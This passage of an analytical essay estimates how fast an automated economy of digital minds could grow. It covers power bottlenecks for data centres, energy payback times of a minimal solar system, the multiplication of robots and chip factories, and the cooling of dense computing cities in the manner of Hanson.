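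Others think the problem is mostly price, and that AI companies can afford it. Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in December 2025, in a piece that Epoch AI summarises, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky argues that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

The figures for New Carlisle strongly support this argument. The site cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or $32 per watt. An analyst estimated the price of US gas turbine orders in late 2025 at $2,500 per kilowatt, or $2.50 per watt, and GE Vernova's chief executive accepted this as a fair illustration of the market. At that price, generators for the whole site would cost $2.8 billion, or $4.7 billion with 70% extra capacity. Even if the price doubled, generators with the extra capacity would cost about a quarter as much as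 the site. If the finished site stood idle for a year for lack of power, its owner would lose up to $7 billion of its value.

AI companies can outbid almost anyone for a turbine, but until factories expand, this only diverts power from other buyers, such as a utility in Brazil. Computing can grow this way for some time because its share of the world's electricity is small, and the IEA projects that data centres will use only about 3% in 2030. Five more doublings of their use would take nearly all of that year's supply. Long before then, growth would have to come from new power plants, however much buyers could pay.

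Both sides are therefore partly right. Limited power has delayed and moved many projects, but computing capacity has still grown 2.5-fold a year, and other inputs are scarce too. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. Shayle Kann, who hosts a Latitude Media podcast, agreed on the show that the power bottleneck was real, but thought that the incentives of the people describing it deserved more attention.

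### What cheap automated labour would change

China shows how much of the American problem is institutional. It added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar power in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage, according to *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* in the newsletter Tech Trenches. The figures are not directly comparable, because China's excludes new coal and nuclear plants, while the American one excludes rooftop panels and includes batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. Wind and solar also produce far less than their rated capacity on average. If China's new equipment averages a sixth of its rating, it delivers about 72 gigawatts, which is still more than the IEA's figure for all the world's data centres. On a tour of China's AI hubs, the technology analyst Rui Ma found that people there treated energy availability "as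 a given" (quoted in Roytburg, 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*).

China did this with human workers and ordinary technology, so physical limits are not why American projects wait so long. But even China's pace is slow by the standards of a digital-mind economy. At 72 gigawatts a year, China would need about 280 years to add 20 terawatts, enough to double the baseline once.

Cheap automated labour would help most with the equipment shortages. Digital minds and robots could staff turbine and transformer factories around the clock and build more factories, along with the foundries and steel mills that supply them. They could make up for the shortage of electricians and run connection studies in hours instead of months. Faster studies might help more than they seem to, because shorter waits would give developers less reason to clog the queue with speculative requests.

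Concrete would still have to cure, large castings would have to cool, and heavy equipment would have to cross oceans, but these steps take days or months. xAI took 122 days, which suggests how quickly a site can start up when the turbines are available and nobody waits for the grid.

Labour would help much less with permits, landowners and local opposition. A digital mind could write an environmental review in an afternoon, but the public comment period would still last as long as the law requires. Opposition might grow if people blamed the data centres for taking their jobs. A country that kept such rules might lose the industry to one that waived them. Where builders have permission, the pace would depend on how fast existing factories and power plants can be used to build more of both, and on how long each new power plant takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

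## How fast could an automated energy system copy itself?

Economists can estimate how fast factories and power plants could build more of themselves by using input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

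### The self-reproduction rate

An input-output table shows what each industry uses to make its products. The entry for aluminium, for example, shows how many cents of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of metal. Companion tables show what buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The latest detailed US tables cover about 400 industries in 2017.

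The calculation is easiest to see in an economy that makes only one product, a machine that can make more machines. Suppose a fraction a of its output goes back in as parts, and a fraction d replaces machines that wear out. Producing one unit a year takes k units of machinery. If the economy reinvests everything that is left, it grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d) / k

With a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and k = 0.5, growth is 0.8 a year and output doubles in just over ten months.

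In a real economy, x is a list of every industry's output, and A, D and K are tables of the ingredients, replacements and machinery that each industry needs per unit of output. The balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

With most mixes of industries, some products run short while others pile up. One mix uses everything it produces and grows fastest. Its growth rate g is called the self-reproduction rate, or the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to find it.

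Binder calculated this rate for the United States in a four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumed that robots with $30,000 bodies replace manual workers, that computers do the thinking at Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He doubled the equipment needed for mining, to allow for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, and added average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If factories ran at the level their managers say they could sustain in a national emergency, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, doubling in 14 months. If they ran every hour of every week, the rate would be 0.95 a year and the economy would double in nine months. Machines still need maintenance, so a robot economy would probably fall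 between the two.

Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. The growth rate depends more on the share of output that people consume. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months.

Some faster methods need no new technology. Robots do not need offices, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. Factories could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again, because American industry in 1947 used more workers and less machinery for the same output. If labour had been free, the 1947 economy could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as the 2017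 economy. Combining such changes gives Binder's central range for the growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

### Getting from today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The United States makes too many consumer goods, and too few machine tools, to grow at these rates straight away. To estimate how long the change would take, Binder modelled a planner who directs investment among 71 industries without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months, because they start small and can draw resources from other industries. Electricity takes about four years to double, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. It doubles again in another two years.

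Those times apply if the economy reinvests about half of its output and new capacity takes half a year to build. Reinvesting more than about 70% would not shorten them, because the industries that make machinery could not expand any faster. Tearing down shops and offices for their parts would save a few months at most.

The growth could also start from a small base. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate, fully automated sector. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13%, roughly the share the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1%. Investing less than a hundredth as much delays the doubling by only about seven years, because the automated sector's own growth soon outweighs what investors add.

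Binder argues that if robots never manage some jobs, people freed from other work could do them. If one task in 20 still needed a human, production could grow 20-fold, or by more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers.

Binder's work is a good reply to the claim that rapid growth is impossible, but it does not show that anyone will choose such growth. Grilo (2026) says in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, because the model's planner does not need voters' support or permits. If the planner took four years to double the electricity supply, a real country would probably take longer.

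### Why energy is the slowest sector

An energy system cannot grow faster than one divided by its payback time, the time it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. To see why, suppose the system delivers P watts and each extra watt of capacity takes E joules to build. If all the energy goes into expansion, the system adds P/E watts every second:

dP/dt = P / E

Its growth rate is therefore 1/E. Since a watt is a joule per second, joules per watt is a time in seconds, and that time is the energy payback time, T. Other shortages, or energy spent on anything else, can only lower the growth rate, so

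g ≤ 1 / T

For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. The number of such panels could grow at a continuous rate of at most 10% a day, so it would take at least 6.9 days to double.

The same rule applies to any industry that uses its own product. Steel mills contain steel, so they cannot multiply faster than they can make the steel for new mills. The table gives payback times, excluding construction delays, from Binder's series for an economy without offices and other overheads of human workers. It covers one version of this economy that keeps today's energy sources and another that runs on electricity from present-day solar farms.

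| Industry | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Shortest doubling time for the whole economy** | **7 months** | **17 months** |

With solar electricity, the 572-day payback limits growth to 0.64 a year. The needs of the other industries lower it further, to 0.48.

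With today's energy sources, no single industry comes close to setting the limit on growth. The 41-day energy payback time of oil and gas would allow a growth rate of 9 per year, but the whole economy can reach only 1.15 because the energy, steel and machinery industries all have to supply one another. Even if energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, which means doubling every five or six months. Very fast growth therefore requires a short energy payback time, but that alone is far from enough.

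Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while, but cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would badly damage the climate. A nuclear plant could in principle generate in days or weeks as much energy as was used to build it, but nuclear plants are large and slow to build. The remaining question is how much faster solar power could reproduce itself if engineers designed it for that purpose.

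### A solar power system designed for fast growth

Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive outdoors for 25 years. A long life is of little use in a fleet that doubles every few months, because most panels are new. Binder therefore worked out a system in which each part lasts one year and uses as little material as possible.

The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over soil, and robots unroll it and staple it to the ground. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a micrometre thick. One layer captures visible light, and the other captures the near-infrared light that passes through the first. Each square metre of film weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel, and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. Plastic accounts for about half of that energy.

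Sunlight at a good site averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A square metre of panel that is 25% efficient and loses 20% of its output to dust, heat and wiring delivers 40 watts. At that rate, it takes 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days, to generate the 4.1 million joules needed to make the panel alone.

Copper cables carry the current to the middle of each hectare, where a converter raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. The loss in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so sending the same power at twice the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter. The converter uses silicon switches. Silicon carbide switches are better, but their crystals grow too slowly for such a fast expansion. Bare aluminium wires on steel towers then carry the power at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential.

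Iron-air batteries supply power at night. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust again. The batteries return only about 55% of the electricity that goes in, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, so the system needs about a third more panels. But lithium-ion batteries take roughly ten times as much material, and the iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain. Building each megajoule of iron-air storage capacity takes 3.8 megajoules of energy.

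For a system with batteries that sends its power 1,000 kilometres, the energy costs are as follows.

| Part | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| **Total** | **0.90 MJ** | **10.4 days** |

More than half of the cost comes from moving the electricity. The payback time would be 28 days if the electricity were sent 3,000 kilometres, but 4.3 days if it were used next to the panels, or 1.7 days there without batteries. A computing centre in a sunny desert could therefore expand its power supply much faster than one of Hanson's dense cities that gets its electricity from far away.

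These figures assume that making each kilogram of material takes as much energy as it does now. Chemistry sets a minimum for each process, such as turning iron ore into iron, however good the equipment is. If every process reached its minimum, the payback time at 1,000 kilometres would fall to 3.4 days. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of effort have barely improved that ratio.

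### Delays and factories

A ten-day payback time would allow the system to double every week, but only if new panels worked as soon as somebody spent the energy to make them. In reality the energy goes in earlier, and the delay has a cost, because the same energy could have built something that was already producing more. In an economy growing at rate g, a joule spent a time τ too early costs as much as e^(gτ) joules spent at the last moment. The limit on growth becomes

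g × T × e^(gτ) = 1

With enough robots and no waiting between steps, the average delay for the 1,000-kilometre system is 2.4 days. Refining copper takes about a week, but the system uses little copper. Most of the delay comes from installation and waiting for sunrise. With T at 10.4 days, this delay raises the shortest doubling time from 7.2 days to 8.7.

The smelters and factories that make the parts also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, might take 2.6 terajoules to build and produce metal each year that takes a total of 62 terajoules to make. After 16 days, the energy used to make its metal matches the energy used to build the cell. If the economy grew slowly, the energy used to build the cell would be spread over years of production. But at a growth rate of g, the average age of equipment is only 1/g, so at 10% growth per day the average cell has been running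 for just ten days.

Each step's energy cost therefore rises by a factor of 1 + gb, where b is the step's break-even time, 16 days for the smelting cell. Adding up all the steps gives a total payback time of T + Sg, where S is the sum of each step's own payback time multiplied by its break-even time. The growth rate then satisfies

g × (T + Sg) = 1

For the 1,000-kilometre system, S is 154 days squared, and aluminium smelting and transmission tower manufacturing contribute almost half of that. Solving the equation gives growth of 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Each factory also takes two to five weeks to build, partly because a furnace lining cracks if it heats up too quickly. Including all the delays increases the doubling time to 16 days.

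| System | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time with factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the panels, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Next to the panels, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Including factories in the calculation makes the most difference for the simplest system. Its payback time is a sixth of that of the 1,000-kilometre system with batteries, but its doubling time is more than half that system's, because both need smelters and plastics plants. Shipping and storage would add further delay, but even with waits of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, all four systems would still double in about ten days to a month.

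### How far to trust the solar estimate

Nobody has built such a system, and several of its parts are still laboratory products. Perovskites break down in moist air, and the best cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency only in the laboratory. But if the panels failed early, it would matter little, because making them takes only 1.8 days of the system's energy output. Replacing all of them every three months would use about 2% of that output.

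The battery has a similar weakness. Researchers have run its preferred catalyst for only hundreds of hours, and the system needs it to last a year. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55% to 50%, which would slow growth slightly.

A larger risk is that a film this thin would not survive wind, hail and rough handling. If a workable panel took ten times as much energy to make, the payback time at 1,000 kilometres would rise to about 26 days. Ignoring factories and delays, the system could then double every 18 days instead of every seven, which is still far faster than present-day solar farms allow.

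The factory estimates are harder to check. Binder used Anthropic's Claude models to help design the power system, to size the 36 kinds of plant that make its parts, and to estimate how long each would take to build. An AI model can easily leave out a pump or a spare furnace, and nobody has tested these plants. Most are one to six times lighter than comparable plants today, for the same production. The trucks are an outlier at 19 times better than today's fleet, mainly because they run nonstop.

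With the equipment that American industry used in 2017 instead of these plant designs, the 1,000-kilometre system could still double in 32 days, before counting delays. Errors in the designs could therefore lengthen the doubling time from two weeks to a month or more, but probably not to a year.

The more important limitation is that these figures cover only energy. The oil and gas industry's payback time would let an economy double in 28 days, but the economy that contains it needs seven months to double. The rest of industry could also hold back growth based on the new solar design if it did not speed up as well. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep pace, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains. So if the solar design works, energy payback does not rule out Hanson's monthly doubling, but nobody has shown that the whole economy could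 grow that fast.

### How fast could robots multiply?

In Forethought's analysis, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast robots could copy themselves. One method compares the value of what factories produce with what the factories cost. US manufacturing adds value equal to about half of its physical capital each year, so it would take about two years to replace itself. Running day and night would roughly offset the cost of labour, and better management by AI might make factories two to four times as productive, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

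Their other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for a copy of itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and twice as well, would produce $240,000 of work a year and could earn back a $100,000 price in five months. But that price assumes that the factories already exist and that their cost is spread over many years. Having to build the factories as well raises the estimate to between one and two years, though cheap AI engineers might lower it to about one year.

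Both methods give results close to Binder's for the whole economy, which is somewhat reassuring, but all three start from similar data on what American capital costs and produces. Davidson and Hadshar are also less certain than the agreement suggests, since they put the doubling time at about a year in one place and "a few years" in another.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles a certain number of times, and they estimate that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines that reproduce in days or weeks do not seem physically impossible. Growing from the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots built so far to the 100 trillion they think sunlight could power would take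 about 30 doublings, enough to bring the doubling time below a day if the learning continued.

However, robots can double so many times only because there are so few of them now. Power stations, mines and steel mills already exist in large numbers and have much less room to grow. Shulman's limit of 8,000 terawatts is only 8.6 doublings above the baseline. If the energy system's growth rate doubled after every three doublings of its size, its doubling time would fall from one year to about seven weeks by the time power use reached that limit. The economy would therefore run out of room to grow before its doubling time came near the two-week limit of the minimal solar design.

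### Are chip factories the bottleneck?

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory argues in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that chip production would limit overall growth. Production capacity for the most advanced chips is growing by about 14% a year. Even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable robots were available, the engineer expects capacity to grow by only 17% to 18% a year over the next two or three years. At 18%, capacity would take more than four years to double.

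One argument is that chipmaking has delays that intelligence cannot remove. A wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, can take months to complete thousands of steps. A fault at step 50 may not show up until step 350, so engineers have to run real wafers, study the failures and try again. Getting a new process to produce enough working chips has usually taken one or two years. Robots would not help much because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except repairs.

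Advanced chips also depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the company to be the main constraint on the growth of AI computing by 2030.

The engineer has good reasons for expecting delays, but calls the 20% to 30% improvement in the growth rate a guess, and recent figures make it look low. ASML can build about 65 of its standard extreme ultraviolet machines this year, plans to raise that by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). Both increases together would bring output to about 110 machines a year. At 30% a year, output doubles in 2.6 years, and ASML would achieve this growth mostly with human workers. It is also cutting the time from starting assembly to shipping from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less, according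 to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Still, the engineer would want to see more than 200 machines a year within two years before accepting that the bottleneck is mainly organisational, and ASML plans far fewer.

Binder replies that chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to expand chipmaking enormously. Long lead times would then matter less, because each round of construction could be much larger than the one before. Critics doubt that such a complicated industry could expand that quickly, however much money is spent on it, and Binder concedes that one of the broader industries in the tables could contain a hidden chip bottleneck.

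Computers take only ten days to do as much computing as went into making them. Using that figure, the delay formula gives a rough estimate that computing capacity could double in about five months even if builders had to commit all the inputs two years before the new computers started work. With a one-year delay, it could double in about three months. These limits are optimistic because they count only the computing that goes into making more computers and leave out the optics, chemicals and machine tools. But they support Binder's claim that long delays need not prevent the economy from doubling every year.

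Computing could not double every month unless the average delay fell to about nine weeks, and making the wafers alone can take longer. Unless manufacturers find a much faster way to make chips, computing would therefore grow more slowly than the minimal solar power system could. They could avoid the shortage of lithography machines by making older kinds of chip that do not need them, but those chips use more electricity for the same work, so each digital mind would need more power.

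## How can heat be removed from a dense computing city?

A city of digital minds has to get rid of heat as fast as it draws electricity. This would be easier if the computers were far apart, but Hanson expects them to crowd together, because distance hinders fast minds more than slow ones.

Hanson's 15-kilometre limit on meetings between typical ems comes from human reaction time, which is about a tenth of a second. At a thousand times human speed, reaction time is 0.1 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so the practical limit is nearer 10 kilometres. At a million times human speed, the fibre limit would be about 10 metres.

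Space near the centre would therefore be expensive. *Infrastructure*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, predicts that city centres will rise higher, extend deeper underground, and use hardware that does more computing per cubic metre even if it costs more.

Such a city could need a lot of power. On 2026 hardware, a mind that takes 10¹⁵ operations a second at human speed would draw about 140 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed. One terawatt, a twentieth of the baseline, would support 7 million of these sped-up minds, roughly the population of Hong Kong.

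When a city doubles in width and keeps its shape, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold. If each cubic metre gives off as much heat as before, twice as much heat has to leave through each square metre of surface. A round city 15 kilometres across covers 177 square kilometres, so if it gave off one terawatt of heat, each square metre would have to shed 5,700 watts, about 28 times the average sunlight at a good solar site. A roof radiating all of this heat would reach about 290 °C, so the city would need a moving fluid to carry the heat away.

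### Getting heat out of the chips

Data centres already face a small version of this problem. A rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large fridge, drew around 7 kilowatts in 2021. NVIDIA's Blackwell racks draw about 120 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*). The company planned to launch a 600-kilowatt rack, Kyber, in the second half of 2027, according to its chief executive (quoted in DatacenterDynamics, *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*). Circuit-board problems have reportedly delayed it to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). The industry still expects racks to get hotter, and China is writing its first national standard for liquid cooling as they approach a megawatt (Li, 2026, *China writes its first national liquid-cooling standard as AI racks approach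 1MW*).

Air cannot remove enough heat from racks like these. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. In direct liquid cooling, a metal plate with narrow channels sits on each chip, and pumps push water through the channels. The warm water passes its heat to a second loop that runs outside, where either fans blow air over the pipes (a dry cooler) or water evaporates from them (a cooling tower).

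NVIDIA's Rubin systems cool every component with liquid and have no fans inside. The coolant can enter at up to 45 °C, according to Parker (2026) in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, a post on the company's blog. It leaves at about 55 °C, according to Zhong (2026) in *英伟达Rubin平台实现100%全液冷*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168.

Warm coolant saves energy because heat flows unaided only from hot to cold. Water at 45 °C can lose heat to outdoor air on almost any day, whereas water at 20 °C often needs refrigeration. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) modelled cooling systems in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. With dry coolers, coolant at 49 °C was warm enough to avoid refrigeration for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone, although the city of Abu Dhabi needed 50 °C. With cooling towers, 33 °C was enough. Compared with air cooling,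 both systems cut the energy used for cooling by 25% to 56% at typical temperatures.

Hotter coolant also makes chips leak more current, which wastes energy. For present-day chips and cooling towers, Zhang and colleagues found that total energy use was lowest with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco.

Cooling the chips themselves is unlikely to set the limit. Zhong reports that the power drawn by the most powerful chips has risen from 400 watts to 2,300 in six years. A Rubin chip has roughly 16 square centimetres of silicon, so 2,300 watts is about 140 watts per square centimetre. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, water in microscopic channels removed 3,000 watts per square centimetre. Pumping the water took only 0.9 watts per square centimetre, or 0.03% of the heat removed.

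### Hanson's branching pipes

Cooling a whole city is a different problem, because water from the centre has to travel past everything else. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, proposes a network like an animal's blood vessels. A few huge pipes bring in cold fluid and branch repeatedly until small pipes reach every computer, and a matching network carries the hot fluid out.

Hanson argues that cooling with piped fluid works at almost any scale. If the fluid's temperature and pressure and the heat produced per cubic metre stay the same, the share of the city's volume taken up by pipes grows only with the logarithm of that volume. Each doubling of the city adds one more size of pipe, and each size takes up the same extra share. Growing from a one-litre computer to a city 15 kilometres wide and 100 metres tall takes about 44 doublings. If pipes filled half of that city, each doubling would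 have added about one percentage point, and the next would raise their share from 50% to about 51%.

A city's economic output is often modelled as growing slightly faster than the activity inside it, for example as activity to the power 1.1. Any such power eventually outgrows a logarithm, so Hanson concludes that larger cities can easily pay for their extra cooling if they have plenty of cold water or air nearby.

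The weak point is the speed of the water. The volume of water in the pipes equals the flow multiplied by the time the water spends in them. In a city twice as wide, water must travel twice as far, so if it moves no faster, it spends twice as long in the pipes, and they take up twice the share of the city. As *Beyond Biology* explains for blood vessels, a network that doubles also needs a new trunk, longer and wider than its other branches, so its volume more than doubles.

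Dodds (2009), in *On the optimal form of branching supply and collection networks*, showed that, in general, the volume of a network carrying fluid at constant speed grows as V^(4/3), where V is the volume it serves. The network's volume keeps pace with V only if the fluid moves faster in the trunks, at a speed at least proportional to the distance from the places it supplies. A speed exactly proportional to that distance gives Hanson's logarithm.

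At rest, large animals produce less heat per unit of volume than small ones. Blood moves at about the same speed in both and takes up about the same share of the body. Dodds concludes that large animals must have fewer active capillaries per unit of volume, so that resting metabolic rate grows no faster than mass to the power 2/3. (Some measurements put the exponent nearer 3/4.) A city with a fixed water speed would likewise have to halve its heat per cubic metre each time it doubled its width.

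Faster water needs more pumping. In a large pipe, the flow is turbulent, and the pressure lost to friction is

Δp = f × (L / D) × ρv² / 2

where L is the pipe's length, D its diameter, v the speed of the water, ρ its density and f a friction factor, about 0.01 for a wide, smooth tunnel. If a city doubles its width, the length and diameter of its pipes, and the speed of its water, the pressure loss quadruples. Hanson's post says that the loss grows only with the logarithm of the city's volume for both smooth and turbulent flow. That is right for smooth flow, but at one metre a second water flows smoothly only in pipes about two millimetres wide or less. In the mains of a city, the loss would grow much faster than Hanson says.

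The energy needed for pumping starts as a very small share of the heat removed. A cubic metre of water that warms by 20 °C absorbs 84 million joules, and pushing it against one bar of pressure, or 100,000 pascals, takes only 100,000 joules. Each bar therefore requires pumping energy equal to about 0.12% of the heat removed. Water moving at 5 metres a second through a ten-metre tunnel loses about 0.9 bar over the 7.5 kilometres from the edge of the city to its centre, and as much again on the way out, so pumping it both ways takes about 0.2% of the heat. Zhang and colleagues estimate a higher share, 0.5% to 1%, for the pumps inside an advanced data centre.

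If the water speeds up in proportion, pumping it through the main tunnels would take power equal to about 4% of the heat output in a city 60 kilometres wide, and about 14% in one 120 kilometres wide. Water in the larger city would move at 40 metres a second and probably wear out the tunnels. Cooling therefore limits the size of a city, but only at several times the distance at which typical ems could still meet.

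### How dense would Hanson's cities be?

A Blackwell rack occupies about 1.5 cubic metres, so it gives off around 80 kilowatts per cubic metre. A human brain, at 20 watts in 1.2 litres, gives off about 17 kilowatts per cubic metre. Today's hardware therefore already gives off more heat per cubic metre than the tissue it would replace. Kyber would give off even more, although Lockwood notes that the 2025 prototype needed a second rack beside it for power and cooling.

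Hanson expects pipes to fill roughly half of a city, a figure based on how much the city would spend on cooling rather than on the geometry of pipes. To check whether this is plausible, suppose that Blackwell racks fill half of a city 15 kilometres wide and 100 metres tall. The average heat output, q, is then 40 kilowatts per cubic metre. The average point in a round city is 2.5 kilometres from the edge. The share of the volume that the pipes fill, counting both directions, is

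share = 2 × q × d / (c × ΔT × v)

where d is the average distance, c is the heat that warms a cubic metre of water by one degree (4.2 million joules), ΔT is the rise in temperature and v is the speed. With a rise of 20 °C and a speed of 5 metres a second, the share is 48%. The smallest pipes would add a little more, but Hanson's figure looks about right even for a city packed with present-day racks.

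That city would give off about 700 terawatts, 35 times what humanity now uses. No existing site comes close. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists Meta and Google sites in Nebraska of about 364 hectares each. A gigawatt data centre on a site that size would give off about 275 watts per square metre of land, compared with 5,700 for the one-terawatt city and 4 million for the packed one.

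| | Heat per square metre of land | Compared with a gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt campus on 364 hectares | 275 W | 1 |
| One-terawatt city, 15 km wide | 5,700 W | 20 times |
| City half full of Blackwell racks, 100 m tall | 4 million W | 14,000 times |

So Hanson's cities would differ from today's data centers mainly in how many racks stand side by side and on top of one another. The racks would not need to be hotter.

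The pipes could be smaller if each litre of coolant carried more heat. Hanson suggests pumping in a slurry of ice and water and pumping the water out when it is close to boiling. If a fifth of the slurry is ice, each kilogram absorbs 67 kilojoules as the ice melts and about 400 more as the water warms to 95 °C. That is 5.6 times as much as water absorbs when it warms by 20 °C, so the pipes of the packed city would need only about 9% of its volume. But the hardware would have to run at nearly 100 °C, and present chips work badly at that temperature. Making the ice would also take energy, unless it came from nature.

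### Rivers, the sea, evaporation and air

Once the heat reaches the edge of the city, something outside has to absorb it. For water, the flow Q needed to remove a power P is

Q = P / (c × ΔT)

If cooling water warms by 20 °C, removing one gigawatt of heat takes 12 cubic metres of water a second, and removing one terawatt takes 12,000. The Mississippi carries about 17,000. The table compares water cooling with other ways of removing the same heat.

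| Method | For 1 GW | For 1 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Water warmed by 20 °C | 12 m³/s | 12,000 m³/s |
| River or sea water warmed by 3 °C | 80 m³/s | 80,000 m³/s |
| Water evaporated in cooling towers | 0.34 m³/s | 340 m³/s |
| Air warmed by 20 °C | 41,000 m³/s | 41 million m³/s |

Rivers are a poor choice for anything this large. One terawatt would warm the whole Mississippi by 14 °C. Water holds about a third less oxygen at 30 °C than at 10 °C, and fish need more oxygen as they get warmer. French nuclear plants already cut their output in some heatwaves to protect the rivers that cool them. All the rivers on Earth together carry about 1.2 million cubic metres of water a second, so warming every one of them by 3 °C would absorb 15 terawatts, which is less than the baseline.

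The sea is much larger. A strong coastal current can carry a million cubic metres a second, and warming it by 3 °C would absorb 12 terawatts. The intakes would kill plankton, fish eggs and larvae, and the hot outflow would harm life near the coast unless engineers mixed it quickly with cold water. The warmed water must then lose its heat, mostly through evaporation and radiation. A sea surface loses very roughly 40 watts more per square metre for each degree it warms, so one terawatt would keep a patch about 100 kilometres across 3 °C warmer. The 700-terawatt city would need a patch of nearly 6 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of the Mediterranean, and that much heat would be a problem for the whole planet's climate.

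Evaporative cooling needs far less water because evaporating a kilogram absorbs about 2.4 million joules, some 29 times as much as warming it by 20 °C. However, that water is lost as vapour instead of flowing back. Zhang and colleagues calculate that cooling towers running year-round would evaporate 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, with a median of 1.21 and the highest values in hot, dry climates. At the median, a one-terawatt city would evaporate more than half as much water as the Colorado River carries. Far smaller demands already cause friction, as in The Dalles, Oregon, where Google's data centres accounted for 29% of the city's water use in 2021.

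Dry coolers use no water, and Parker writes that NVIDIA's reference design relies on them. They suit a single data centre because the wind brings fresh air. In a city 15 kilometres wide, the coolers downwind would take in air that the coolers upwind had already heated. A wind of 10 metres a second, mixed through the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, would carry 150 million cubic metres of air across such a city each second. One terawatt would warm all of that air by 5.5 °C. The hot air would rise, and in humid places it would probably form clouds and storms. Air cooling could not remove 700 terawatts.

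Some of the heat could be used before it is released. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (2026) assumes that operators can recover 46% of the waste heat from AI servers without accelerator chips and 89% from servers with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Heat pumps would then raise its temperature to run machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Data centres could also heat homes or desalinate water. At 89% recovery, a one-gigawatt site could heat about 600,000 homes that each need 1.5 kilowatts on average over the year. A one-terawatt city could heat about 600 million, more homes than Europe has, but the heat would still leak from them into the air. Little of the heat could be turned back into electricity, since even a perfect engine running between water at 55 °C and a sea at 8 °C could convert only 14% of it.

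### Would the cities stand on cold coasts?

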